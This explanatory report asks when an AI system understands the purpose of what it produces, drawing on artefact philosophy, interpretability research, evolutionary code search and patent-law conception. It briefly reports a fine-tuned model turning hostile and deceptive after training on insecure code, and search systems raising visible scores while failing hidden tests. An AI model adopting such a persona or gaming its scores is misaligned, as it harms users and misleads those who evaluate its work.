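# When can an AI system be said to understand the purpose of what it produces?

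## What the question asks and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce molecules, machine parts, computer programs and mathematical proofs, and many of these work. A system may produce a working output because it has some grasp of what the output is for, or because it generated many candidates and kept whichever one passed a test. An engineer needs to know which of these happened to decide how far to trust a design outside the conditions in which it was tested. Lawyers and philosophers have their own reasons for asking. In this report, "purpose" and "function" both mean the effect for which somebody designed, selected or used an output.

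Suppose an engineer needs a bracket to hold a pump against a wall. She uses an optimiser, a program that improves a design by repeated trial, and gives it the positions of the bolts, the weight of the pump and a limit on how far the metal may bend. The program varies the shape, calculates the stresses in each variant and keeps the light ones that stay within the limit. Generating candidates and keeping those that score well on a given test is called search. The program eventually returns a bracket that holds the pump.

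Four claims about this bracket are easy to confuse. The first is that the bracket has a purpose, which is to hold the pump. The second is that the people who built or ran the optimiser knew that purpose. The third is that the optimiser represented the purpose, meaning that something inside it stood for holding up a pump. The fourth is that it used this representation to arrive at the shape. The bracket plainly has a purpose, and the engineer plainly knew it. The optimiser used numbers for the load and the bending limit, but nothing in it stood for a pump or for the fact that somebody wanted one fixed to a wall. A language model trained on thousands of engineering manuals and given the same job may well represent pumps and what brackets do for them, and still copy a standard shape from a manual without that representation affecting the drawing. Someone who says that a system understood what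 it made is usually claiming that a representation of the purpose shaped the output (US patent law has a related requirement for human inventors, called conception), and a working bracket is not by itself evidence of that.

### Where a function comes from

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function, but many say it is the designer's intention. Karen Neander, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*, held that a designer gives a thing a function just by selecting it for an effect they believe or hope it will have. The thing has that function immediately, with no prior history needed. On this view, a woman who drives in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel the function of driving in nails.

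Eaton (2020) argues in *Artifacts and Their Functions* that this common-sense view is wrong. Makers are often mistaken about what their inventions will turn out to be for. Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, talking books and keeping the last words of the dying, and music was almost an afterthought. Teflon came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. Eaton also objects that a goal in the maker's head cannot pass into a lump of metal without "magic or something like it".

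Eaton prefers the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account, in which function depends on a history of selection. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. A heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. A function can also change while the shape stays the same. Breeders first selected the basset hound's long ears for trapping scent, and now select them largely because people find them cute.

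A simpler idea is that a thing is for whatever people use it for. Eaton objects that many uses are incidental, and that on this view a broken thing would have no function. According to one survey, only one paper clip in ten ever holds papers together, and a belt buckle that happens to stop a bullet is still a belt buckle. Robert Cummins offered a more careful version, which ties a component's function to the part it plays in a larger system. Beth Preston accepts this kind of function alongside the historical kind. Plates are for serving food because of their history, but they also function as saucers under potted plants.

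An optimiser's output is a hard case because it is usually new. The bone-shaped bracket wasn't copied from earlier brackets because they held pumps well. Someone who ties function strictly to selection history can either accept that the bracket has no proper function yet or allow intention to give it one, as Millikan did. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before, but that shade is still for camouflage because the mechanism that produced it has the function of producing camouflage. In the same way, an intention to make a can opener gives the resulting device its function even if the device works by a new method or doesn't work. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas put more weight on the designer, but they don't treat a wish as enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they require a plan for using the object and a justification, based on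 its physical make-up, for expecting the plan to succeed.

The accounts disagree about some details of the bracket. Suppose it has a thin fin that adds nothing to its strength but carries heat away from the pump's motor. Nobody intended the fin to cool anything, so by the intention account cooling is not its function. By Cummins's account it may be, because the fin does cool the motor. By Eaton's account it is not yet, but it will be once the engineer notices the effect and keeps the fin in later models for that reason. The optimiser's own run is arguably a selection history too, since each strut is there because variants that had it scored better. But those variants were only scored in a calculation and never held up a pump. If the calculation left out vibration, the program selected the struts for something slightly different from what the engineer wanted.

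Anyone who asks whether a system understood the purpose of its output has to say which purpose is meant. Usually it is the one the human user intended, and a system could grasp that purpose perfectly and know nothing of the fin. The purpose of the output also differs from the purpose of the system, as an optimiser is for making designs and a bracket is for holding pumps. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) reviews the same rival accounts as they apply to AI systems, which are also artefacts. On Millikan's account, a system's own intentions, if it had any, could give its outputs a function. But an output's function cannot show that the system had intentions, because the engineer's intention would have supplied the same function.

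### What it takes to understand a purpose

Many philosophers think of understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, trace the idea through Wittgenstein, who wrote of "seeing connections", and Stephen Grimm, for whom understanding involves seeing how the parts of a thing relate. They cite Alison Hills and Henk de Regt for the practical side. Somebody who understands can cope with new circumstances and can work out what would happen if something were different. A person might know a hundred facts about a suspension bridge and have no idea what would follow if one of its cables snapped. (Beckmann and Queloz go on to divide understanding into three tiers, of concepts, facts and principles.)

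This gives a fairly definite standard for understanding a purpose. A system that understands what a bracket is for should be able to do more than produce the sentence "this bracket holds a pump." It should be able to tell the features that serve the purpose, such as the rib under the upper bolt, from those that do not, such as a corner rounded for looks. It should know what would defeat the purpose, for example a wall of soft plaster, salt water, or a pump three times as heavy. It should also know what could do the job instead, such as a thicker plate in place of the rib or a shelf in place of the whole bracket.

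The optimiser meets this standard to a small degree. If the engineer doubles the load, it will return a thicker bracket, which in a limited way answers a question about what would happen if something were different. It cannot answer a question about salt water, because its calculation does not include corrosion, and it would never propose a shelf. Understanding seems to come in degrees here, and it is partly a matter of judgement how wide a range of such questions a system must handle before we can say it understands.

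Some evidence suggests that language models track what an object's purpose depends on, at least when the object is someone else's. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe an experiment by Musker and Pavlick on OpenAI's GPT-4. The researchers gave it short stories about household objects. In one, Jane ties thick cloth to a four-foot stick to wipe up a spill, John later presses the object against another spill, and the question is whether it counts as a mop. Different versions changed why the object was made, what the user wanted, how the object was built or what the user did with it. GPT-4 was less likely to apply a word such as "mop" when any one of these didn't fit. A mismatch in how the object was built or used had a larger effect than one in why it was made or what the user wanted, and human subjects showed much the same pattern. Musker and Pavlick did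 not conclude that GPT-4 has a causal model of artefacts, because their only evidence was its answers.

A well-known philosophical example supports their caution. Ned Block imagined a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that gives sensible answers only by looking them up in an enormous table of inputs and suitable replies. No real system could hold a table of that size, but a language model may have met many questions about mops and brackets in training, so good answers to familiar questions are weak evidence of understanding. Good answers to new questions are better evidence, and examining how the model gets its answers may also provide better evidence.

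### Language models and what goes on inside them

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models that developers have trained further in how to respond to people.

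Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with every token, while the weights stay the same from one conversation to the next. At any one point in the computation, the activations form a long list, which researchers treat as a position in a space of thousands of dimensions.

A feature is a direction in that space that responds to one recognisable thing or property. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge appears in English, in another language or in a photograph.

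A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's activations, such as whether a text is about a heavy or a light load. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Steering means changing a model's activations to see how its output changes. When researchers held the bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects what the model writes.

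### What would make the claim true

An attribution is a claim that a particular system has a certain belief, goal or piece of understanding. People who agree on every fact about a system's behaviour and workings can still disagree about an attribution, because they have different ideas of what makes it true.

Interpretationists hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. This definition comes from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), as quoted by Smolin and Wilder (2026) in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. The view goes back to Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) recounts that, for them, having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together.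 In Goldstein and Levinstein's version, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote them. On this view, internal states have no direct bearing on which beliefs and desires a system has. If a system thickens the rib when told that the pump is heavier, changes the alloy when told about the salt water and advises against the plaster wall, an interpretationist has good grounds for saying that it knows what the bracket is for.

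A common objection, which DeVita makes in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, is that this view ascribes mental states to artificial systems that do not have them. For example, one could predict what the bracket optimiser will do by supposing that it wants light brackets. Interpretationists can answer that such a supposition must meet certain conditions. On Goldstein and Lederman's position, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) present it in *Where is the Mind?*, the beliefs and desires must be coherent and fairly simple, and they must yield predictions that are accurate, powerful and tractable. The scoring rule already predicts everything the optimiser does, so supposing that it wants something adds nothing. A language model is a less obvious case. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue that when a model coins a new name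 for a new thing, crediting it with beliefs, desires and intentions explains this more easily than going into the details of its implementation.

Representationalists require more than prediction. In an example from Beckmann and Butlin, a user mentions a personal fact and the model refers to it several replies later. An interpretationist might be content to say that the model formed a belief. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for an internal state that carried the fact and helped produce the later remark. For the bracket, researchers would need to find a state that represents holding up the pump and show that it helps produce the design. If they steer that state towards another purpose, the design should change to suit it.

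A representation must also be capable of being wrong, and it is not obvious how numbers in a network could be wrong about anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think training explains how, drawing on the same theory of function that Eaton applies to artefacts. Natural selection kept toads' visual responses to small, dark, moving objects because they helped toads catch flies. Training likewise keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, and so gives a model's states a function they can fail to perform. Changes to weights are directed, whereas mutations are random, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this difference matters to the theory.

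The representationalist's evidence also has weaknesses. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods which map internal states onto everyday categories such as belief are too fragile to rely on without thorough tests of behaviour. For example, researchers trained Othello-GPT, a small model, on the moves of the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of the board from its activations, and when researchers edited that state, the predicted moves changed to match. By the representationalist's standard, the model represents the board. Yet Goldstein and Levinstein also cite later work suggesting that it chooses its moves with thousands of one-off rules, which does not look much like reasoning about a game. A model might similarly represent a purpose and use it piecemeal.

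A third group regards all such talk as a convenient description. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that loaded words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more like humans than they are. One can take this warning seriously and still use the words. *tools agents and sycophantic things*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends treating a model as having wants and intentions for the length of one conversation, because this helps people predict it and get good work out of it. The essay assumes nothing about whether the model has a mind. On this view, "The model understood what the bracket was for" is shorthand, much as people say that a car does not want to start. Good predictions do not refute this position. Smolin and Wilder found that attributing beliefs to the most capable models predicts their answers and decisions well,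 but they grant that a sceptic could accept all those predictions and still deny that the models believe anything.

The difference between representationalism and interpretationism affects what an experiment can settle. Suppose a model correctly answers every question it has been asked about its bracket, but researchers search its activations thoroughly and find nothing that represents the bracket's purpose. A representationalist now has a reason not to attribute understanding to the model, but an interpretationist doesn't, unless the finding leads someone to expect the model to fail on questions it hasn't yet been asked.

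Consciousness is a separate question. Lederman and Mahowald point out that interpretationism does not require it, and the representationalist's test concerns what a state stands for and what it causes, not how anything feels. A system might understand what a bracket is for without being conscious, so evidence that it understands this would not be evidence that it is conscious.

### Which system the claim is about

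A claim that "the AI" understands something could be about several different things. One is the base model, meaning the architecture and weights apart from any conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the base model as the subject of such claims, partly because it does not change during a conversation and partly because it behaves so differently across contexts that no single description fits it. It may still be the right subject for very general claims, such as that a model knows steel rusts, since every copy draws on the same training.

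Another candidate is one running instance, the model at work on a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin count the processing of one conversation by one model as an instance, wherever it happens, because one chip can serve many conversations at once and successive replies in one conversation may come from data centres in different states. The instance is held together by the model's use, at each new token, of what it computed at earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, which they describe as at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate streams of such information. Some of this information resembles a plan. When Claude was given a line ending in "grab it" and asked for a rhyme, a feature for "rabbit" was active before it wrote the first word of the line that ended in "rabbit". If a different model had taken over halfway through that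 line, it would have received the words already written and would have had to form its own plan. Chalmers's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* instead treats the conversation thread as the subject, which can continue through such a change of model. It describes the thread as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether these are real beliefs and desires.

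Whether the question is about a model or an instance matters in practice. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly from each line of reasoning. Typically, about half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Asking a fresh copy of a model about a design that another instance produced may therefore give a poor idea of what that instance took the design to be for.

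A persona is a stable character that a model adopts, with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. The usual persona is the helpful assistant, but others can replace it, sometimes for odd reasons. After researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave hostile, violent or deceptive answers to half of a set of test questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction in a model's activations that tracks which tasks the model prefers. In the assistant persona, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing phishing emails, but in the "evil" persona it responds strongly to phishing. A probe for a design's purpose might likewise detect what the current persona would take that purpose to be. Beckmann and Butlin consider personas serious candidates for the subject of an attribution,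 but they regard the evidence as preliminary, as *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes.

In many real cases, the output comes from a system that includes more than a model. Suppose a language model proposes ten thousand brackets, a simulator rejects those that bend too far, and an engineer picks one of the twenty that remain. The whole pipeline behaves as if it understood what the bracket was for, as we would expect when it includes an engineer. The language model may have contributed only variety. The pipeline could understand the purpose even if none of its software did, so anyone who wants to credit the model with understanding has to find out how much the simulator and the engineer contributed.

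## Checking whether search alone explains the output

If search alone explains why an output works, the output gives no reason to think that anything in the system understood its purpose. This is worth checking first because it requires only good records and some arithmetic, while testing a model's beliefs requires experiments and examining its activations requires access to them.

### How generate-and-score search works

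The proposer is the part of a search that generates the candidates, such as the routine that varies the shape in the bracket optimiser. It makes each new batch from the candidates that scored best, and the search repeats this until one scores well enough or the budget runs out.

A well-known early product of this method flew on NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which put three 25-kilogram satellites into orbit in March 2006. The satellites carried an antenna that looked like a badly bent paper clip and had been designed by a computer program. The program started from simple shapes and added or altered pieces more or less at random. It calculated a single score for how well each new shape would meet the mission's requirements, discarded the worst shapes and varied the rest.

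The proposer in this case changed shapes blindly, without regard to what an antenna is for. Engineers supplied the purpose through the scoring rule they wrote. If they had scored the shapes for a different radiation pattern, the same program would have bent the wire differently. One can explain why the antenna worked without supposing that the program understood radio.

### When a language model makes the proposals

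Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced the random changes with a language model that rewrites computer programs. *ImprovEvolve* (2026) describes FunSearch as evolving a single Python function that constructs a solution, whereas its successor, AlphaEvolve (2025), can change any block of code. One of AlphaEvolve's problems is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program returns a list of centres and radii, and a short program checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii.

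AlphaEvolve keeps a population of such programs. The language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically provides the evaluator, along with a starting program and a statement of the problem in ordinary language. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to computing on encrypted data, a human programmer sets up all three. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

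The purpose can therefore influence the output through the score, as with the antenna, and through the prompt, where the language model may use it. Later systems also include the purpose in both. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an AlphaEvolve-style search to find grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. It also mentions TTT-Discover, which instead adjusts the model's weights to the problem during the search. AlphaEvolve keeps the weights fixed, so whatever the model knows about the problem comes from its earlier training or from the prompt.

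A program's score can also improve without the program serving its purpose any better. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four AlphaEvolve-like systems. On programming contest problems, they rescored the best programs using hidden tests that the search had never used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems, meaning they improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. On one problem, a system called ShinkaEvolve raised its visible score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests. A blind search overfits whenever the score allows it. A proposer that understood what the program was for might notice that something was wrong, but it might also carry on because it was told to raise the score.

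### How often luck would succeed

Suppose that one random candidate in 10,000 works and that a search scores 20,000 of them. Each candidate has a 0.9999 chance of failing, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 0.135. The search therefore has about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one working design, and on average it will find two. A company that announces one working design from this search is reporting a result that luck would probably have produced anyway, so the result is not evidence of understanding. The chance of finding at least one working design would be about 10 per cent with 1,000 candidates and over 99 per cent with 50,000.

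This calculation assumes the candidates are independent and equally likely to work. In an evolutionary search they are neither, because each new candidate descends from one that scored well. A better way to get the baseline is to run a blind proposer against the same score with the same budget and count its successes.

Other people's attempts count too. If 200 groups each try 100 candidates on a famous problem and one group announces a success, the relevant number of attempts is 20,000, not 100. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples to mathematical conjectures, found with OpenAI's GPT Pro over 12 months. Calculating a hit rate would require knowing how many conjectures the model was asked about. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids this problem by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures, so failures are counted too.

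### What a high hit rate shows

Suppose a language model proposes 1,000 brackets and 50 of them work, while blind changes succeed once in 10,000 tries. The model's success rate is 500 times that baseline. In 1,000 tries, blind changes would produce 0.1 working brackets on average, and they would produce two or more in only about one in 200 such runs. Selection cannot explain the difference, because the designs were good before anything selected them, so the explanation must lie mostly in the model that proposed them.

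Even if search alone doesn't explain the output, the system may not understand its purpose. If programmers restrict a bracket optimiser to triangulated frames, its hit rate will jump, but only the programmers know why triangles are stiff. A language model may reproduce a bracket from a manual in its training data, or the prompt may have included much of the answer.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured how much the prompt can affect the result. The standard prompt that ShinkaEvolve uses for the circle problem gives the model the total to beat, suggests circles of different sizes with larger ones at the centre, and recommends a software package. With this prompt, the system reached the best total from earlier work in all three runs. With a prompt that left out most of the expert advice, it did so in one run out of three. Three runs per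 prompt is a small sample, but the idea of using larger circles at the centre was already in the standard prompt, so a model given that prompt should not be credited with it.

The same researchers also removed the selection loop and simply asked a model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for programs repeatedly, keeping the best. For the same $20 per problem, this matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems. When they also showed the model a random handful of its earlier programs that had run successfully, it did so on six. The evolutionary machinery seems to have added little here, which leaves the model and the people who set up the problem to explain the results. The people contributed a good deal. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all the methods tested had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that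 the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, a further improvement roughly twenty times as large as the first.

Pelleriti and colleagues tried to separate new ideas from mere adjustment. They found that changing numerical constants was the most common kind of edit, while changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to raise its score. They then took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and let a standard optimiser, rather than a language model, adjust the constants for 24 trials. This matched or beat the run's final score in 13 of the 15 cases they compared. The later progress in those runs therefore required no grasp of the problem. But the optimiser did not create the structure of the programs it started from, so that structure still needs explaining.

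Researchers also tested whether breakthroughs were due to luck. For each of 36 moments when a run reached a new best score, they gave a model the original prompt ten more times. It almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the score. So the model could produce fairly good programs from the same prompt more than once. The earlier programs in the prompt may explain part of this result, though, since a model that copied one with small changes would also keep much of its score.

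A more direct test for purpose is to vary what the proposer knows about it. An experimenter could ask the same model for brackets with the purpose stated, with it left out, and with a false purpose in its place. If the hit rate drops when the purpose is missing or false, the model was using the statement. If it doesn't, the model may have worked out the purpose from the starting design, or it may not have used the purpose at all. *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which six versions of an AI agent each looked for a known formula with no hint, with a true hint, and with a false one. Four of the six runs without a hint stopped short, two by missing some cases and two by claiming the formula for only one region of the inputs. One run per version and condition is too few to give reliable hit rates, but the experiment does separate what the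 agent was told from what it found.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a language model helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem, in a way that blind search could hardly have done. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which move each point in space to another point using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the space around a point. Where it is not zero, points very close together never land on the same spot. Keller's conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always undo the first. No two points would then land on the same spot, however far apart they started.

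On 19 July, by the dating of Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Levent Alpöge refuted the conjecture in three dimensions. Alpöge is a mathematician at Anthropic, and he used the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map takes a point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
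- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map by computer in the proof assistant Isabelle within about a day. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

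The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the map can be verified extremely quickly but looks "highly unlikely to be located by brute force." The map has degree seven, so its determinant could in principle contain 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) counts only 360 adjustable coefficients in a general map of this degree. The blind baseline is therefore close to zero, so search alone doesn't explain the map as it explained the antenna.

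But there are better ways to search than brute force. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how somebody could have found the example without AI. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), he starts by fixing the third coordinate as x + x²y + x³z. This is x times another polynomial, and no coordinate of a reversible polynomial map can factor like that. So if he could find two more coordinates that made the determinant a non-zero constant, he would have a counterexample. He guessed that z appears in them only to the first power, which makes the determinant quadratic in z. He then made the coefficients of z² and z vanish one after the other, taking the simplest option whenever he had a choice. The equations then fixed the three unknown numbers that remained. The result is Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

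Someone who follows this route makes a few sensible guesses and never has to solve 1,329 equations at once. Van den Essen had hindsight, since he got the idea for his starting expression from Alpöge's third coordinate. Even so, his derivation shows that Tao's count rules out only blind search. Fable may have worked through a similar chain of simple choices, or tried many restricted forms using algebra software.

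Fable may also have had a geometric idea. Tao's explanation on his blog, What's new, begins with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product, which is where the three colliding points come from. Tao says he has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one later step. If Fable used this idea, it understood a good deal about why the map works. We can't tell from the finished formula whether it did, because the formula is the same either way.

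The records that could show whether search alone explains the output were missing when the news broke. Monash Lens, in *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, noted that nobody had published how Alpöge prompted the model or what it wrote in reply, and in September van den Essen still found it unclear how Alpöge had found the example. *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a post by an internet forum user, described getting Fable to derive the map again. Its advice for the prompt included looking in three dimensions for a map that sends three points to one. This is close to the central idea of Tao's explanation, so the repeat is poor evidence of what the model worked out for itself the first time.

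Fable also had little to understand beyond the scoring test. A counterexample is meant to refute a conjecture, and the conjecture determines what a counterexample must do, so a system that understood the test would understand almost all of the immediate purpose. There is much more to understand about the purpose of a bracket, because no calculation includes everything the engineer cares about.

Akhil Mathew, who suggested the problem to Alpöge, said it would be nice to be able to tell a story about why the example works (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'*). In the same article, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London described understanding a result as fitting it into your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. By that standard, a better test of Fable's understanding would be whether it could build further counterexamples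 from one idea and predict which attempts would fail. People quickly built further counterexamples. A mathematician named Gallagher had an infinite family by the next day, and Gao later extended the construction to every dimension above two. Gao's disclosure says that the main idea was Gao's and that Fable helped with the proofs and the writing.

In other cases, even in mathematics, an output can pass the test without serving its purpose. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* found that some verified counterexamples succeeded only because the conjecture was loosely worded. One appeared to exploit a missing technical condition and did not refute the intended conjecture. A model that submits such a counterexample without comment has passed the test without addressing the intended question. If it adds that the author probably forgot a condition, and then tries to refute the corrected conjecture, it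 has given some evidence that it knows what the conjecture was for.

### People search too

A system that searched for its output may still have understood it. Van den Essen's derivation is itself a search, guided by his knowledge of the subject. Human researchers also try things at random, as they did with the mutant enzymes in the patent case *Invitrogen v. Clontech*. An engineer who tests 500 alloys because her bracket will stand in salt water knows what the bracket is for. If search could have produced an output, that output is no longer evidence of understanding, but this is not evidence that the system lacked understanding. A small number of attempts doesn't prove much either, because someone can copy a bracket from a manual in one attempt.

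If a proposer understands the purpose of a design, each new attempt should depend on why the last one failed. When a bracket bends at the upper bolt, an engineer will strengthen it there, while a blind program is as likely to alter the far corner. Someone with a full record of a search can check for this by comparing each change with the fault that came before it.

The traces that Pelleriti and colleagues collected are not encouraging on this point. About 30 per cent of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines already deleted in the same lineage, usually only a few steps earlier. This would be stronger evidence against understanding if the models knew about the deletions, but they may not have known, because a prompt need not include that history. The researchers suggest including it, which would show how much of the repetition goes away.

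### Records to ask for

Anyone judging an output should ask how many candidates the system tried, including in abandoned runs. For a well-known problem, they should also count other people's attempts. Pelleriti and colleagues call a full record of a run a "search trace". It contains the programs, scores, prompts and choices of model, and shows which program came from which. Few developers will share all of this, but even a count of attempts makes it possible to calculate whether luck could explain the output.

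The count is of little use without a baseline hit rate, which can come from a blind proposer or from the same model with the purpose removed from its prompt. If the model beats the blind proposer by a wide margin but does just as well without being told the purpose, its general skill may explain the output better than an understanding of that output's purpose.

It also matters who wrote the score, and whether they rewrote it after seeing early results. Each time an engineer sees a bad bracket and adds a rule to exclude it, she puts a little more of her understanding into the score. After months, the final bracket may suit its purpose well because she has described that purpose thoroughly.

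The last thing to ask for is a record of everything the proposer was told, including hints, starting designs and feedback as well as the first prompt. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports this in a few sentences. Its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved and asked whether a small counterexample to a related conjecture might therefore exist. The model produced one in four variables with no further human help, and Claude Fable 5, after seeing it, found one in three. Readers can therefore tell that the author supplied the connection between the two conjectures and ChatGPT supplied the four-variable construction.

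## Testing for a definite idea beforehand: conception in patent law

The record of a system's work may include a plan it wrote before producing anything. If the plan already described the design and its purpose, the design was not just a chance result that passed a test. Judges in US patent cases have looked for this kind of evidence about human inventors for more than a century, and their decisions are a good guide to what such a plan must contain.

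### Why the law had to date an idea

Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two parties claimed the same invention, the Patent Office held a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. The winner was normally whoever first reduced the invention to practice, which means making it and showing that it works for its intended purpose. Filing a patent application that described the invention fully enough also counted. But the other party could still win by proving that it had conceived of the invention earlier and had then worked diligently to make it. To settle such claims, judges had to decide when somebody had first had the idea.

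Priority between newer applications depends on filing date, so interferences are becoming rare, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains in *One Battle After Another*. Conception still determines who counts as an inventor when several people worked on a project.

Courts define conception as the formation in the inventor's mind of "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention." The law firm Foley & Lardner traces this wording to Robinson's 1890 treatise, which says that any work left after conception "belongs to the department of construction, not creation."

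### AZT and the idea of a use

Judge Mayer (1994) explained what this definition requires in *Burroughs Wellcome Co. v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.*, a case about AZT, a drug for HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. In late 1984 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome found that AZT worked well against two mouse viruses of the same general kind as HIV. Its scientists met on 5 December to discuss patenting AZT as a treatment for AIDS. On 4 February 1985 they sent some, under a code name, to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US government research agency that could test it on live HIV. By 6 February they had a draft patent application, and on 20 February an NIH scientist telephoned to say that AZT worked.

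Two makers of generic drugs, Barr and Novopharm, later argued that the NIH scientists were co-inventors. They said Burroughs Wellcome had only a hope until the NIH test, because mouse viruses are a poor guide to HIV. The Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, rejected this argument for five of the company's six patents. An inventor need not know that an invention will work, and Mayer added that the inventor need not even believe it will.

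The inventor must have a specific, settled idea of a solution, not just a general goal or a research plan. The idea must be precise enough for a skilled person to carry it out without extensive research. If later experiments keep changing it, it was not settled. Courts also require corroboration, which is evidence independent of the inventor's own word, because nobody can see into an inventor's mind. The draft application provided corroboration. It gave the structure of AZT, explained how to make it into a medicine and treat a patient with it, and listed doses in line with those regulators later approved. Mayer wrote that the draft was not itself the conception, "for conception occurs in the inventors' minds, not on paper."

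Chemists already knew AZT and how to make it. The company's scientists had thought of a new use for it, so the intended use was part of the idea. In *Smith v. Bousquet* (1940), an older case about insecticides, two parties claimed to have thought of using the same known compounds. Neither had in mind which insects a compound would kill or how to apply it, so the court found no conception before the successful tests.

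The sixth AZT patent is even more useful for thinking about purpose. It covered giving AZT to people with HIV to raise their number of T-cells, the white blood cells that the virus destroys. A doctor following this patent would do the same thing as any doctor treating HIV with AZT, but with a different aim. No document stated that the company's scientists had expected T-cells to increase. In their draft plan for the first trial in patients, they told doctors to monitor T-cells, which suggests that they might have expected it. But an NIH scientist testified that nobody knew whether T-cells could recover, since an earlier drug had acted against HIV but apparently hadn't raised their number. Mayer held that the question was what these inventors had in mind, not what a skilled person could have thought of, and the court sent the sixth patent back for further proceedings.

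Judge Lourie dissented on this point. He thought it made no sense to separate a treatment from its inevitable effect, and compared doing so to treating pain with aspirin and calling the mechanism that relieves the pain a second invention. That may be a good reason not to grant two patents. But someone who wants to know what a maker understood has to separate the thing made from its effects, because the maker can foresee one effect and miss another. For example, the fin on the bracket was bound to cool the pump's motor, though nobody had thought of cooling.

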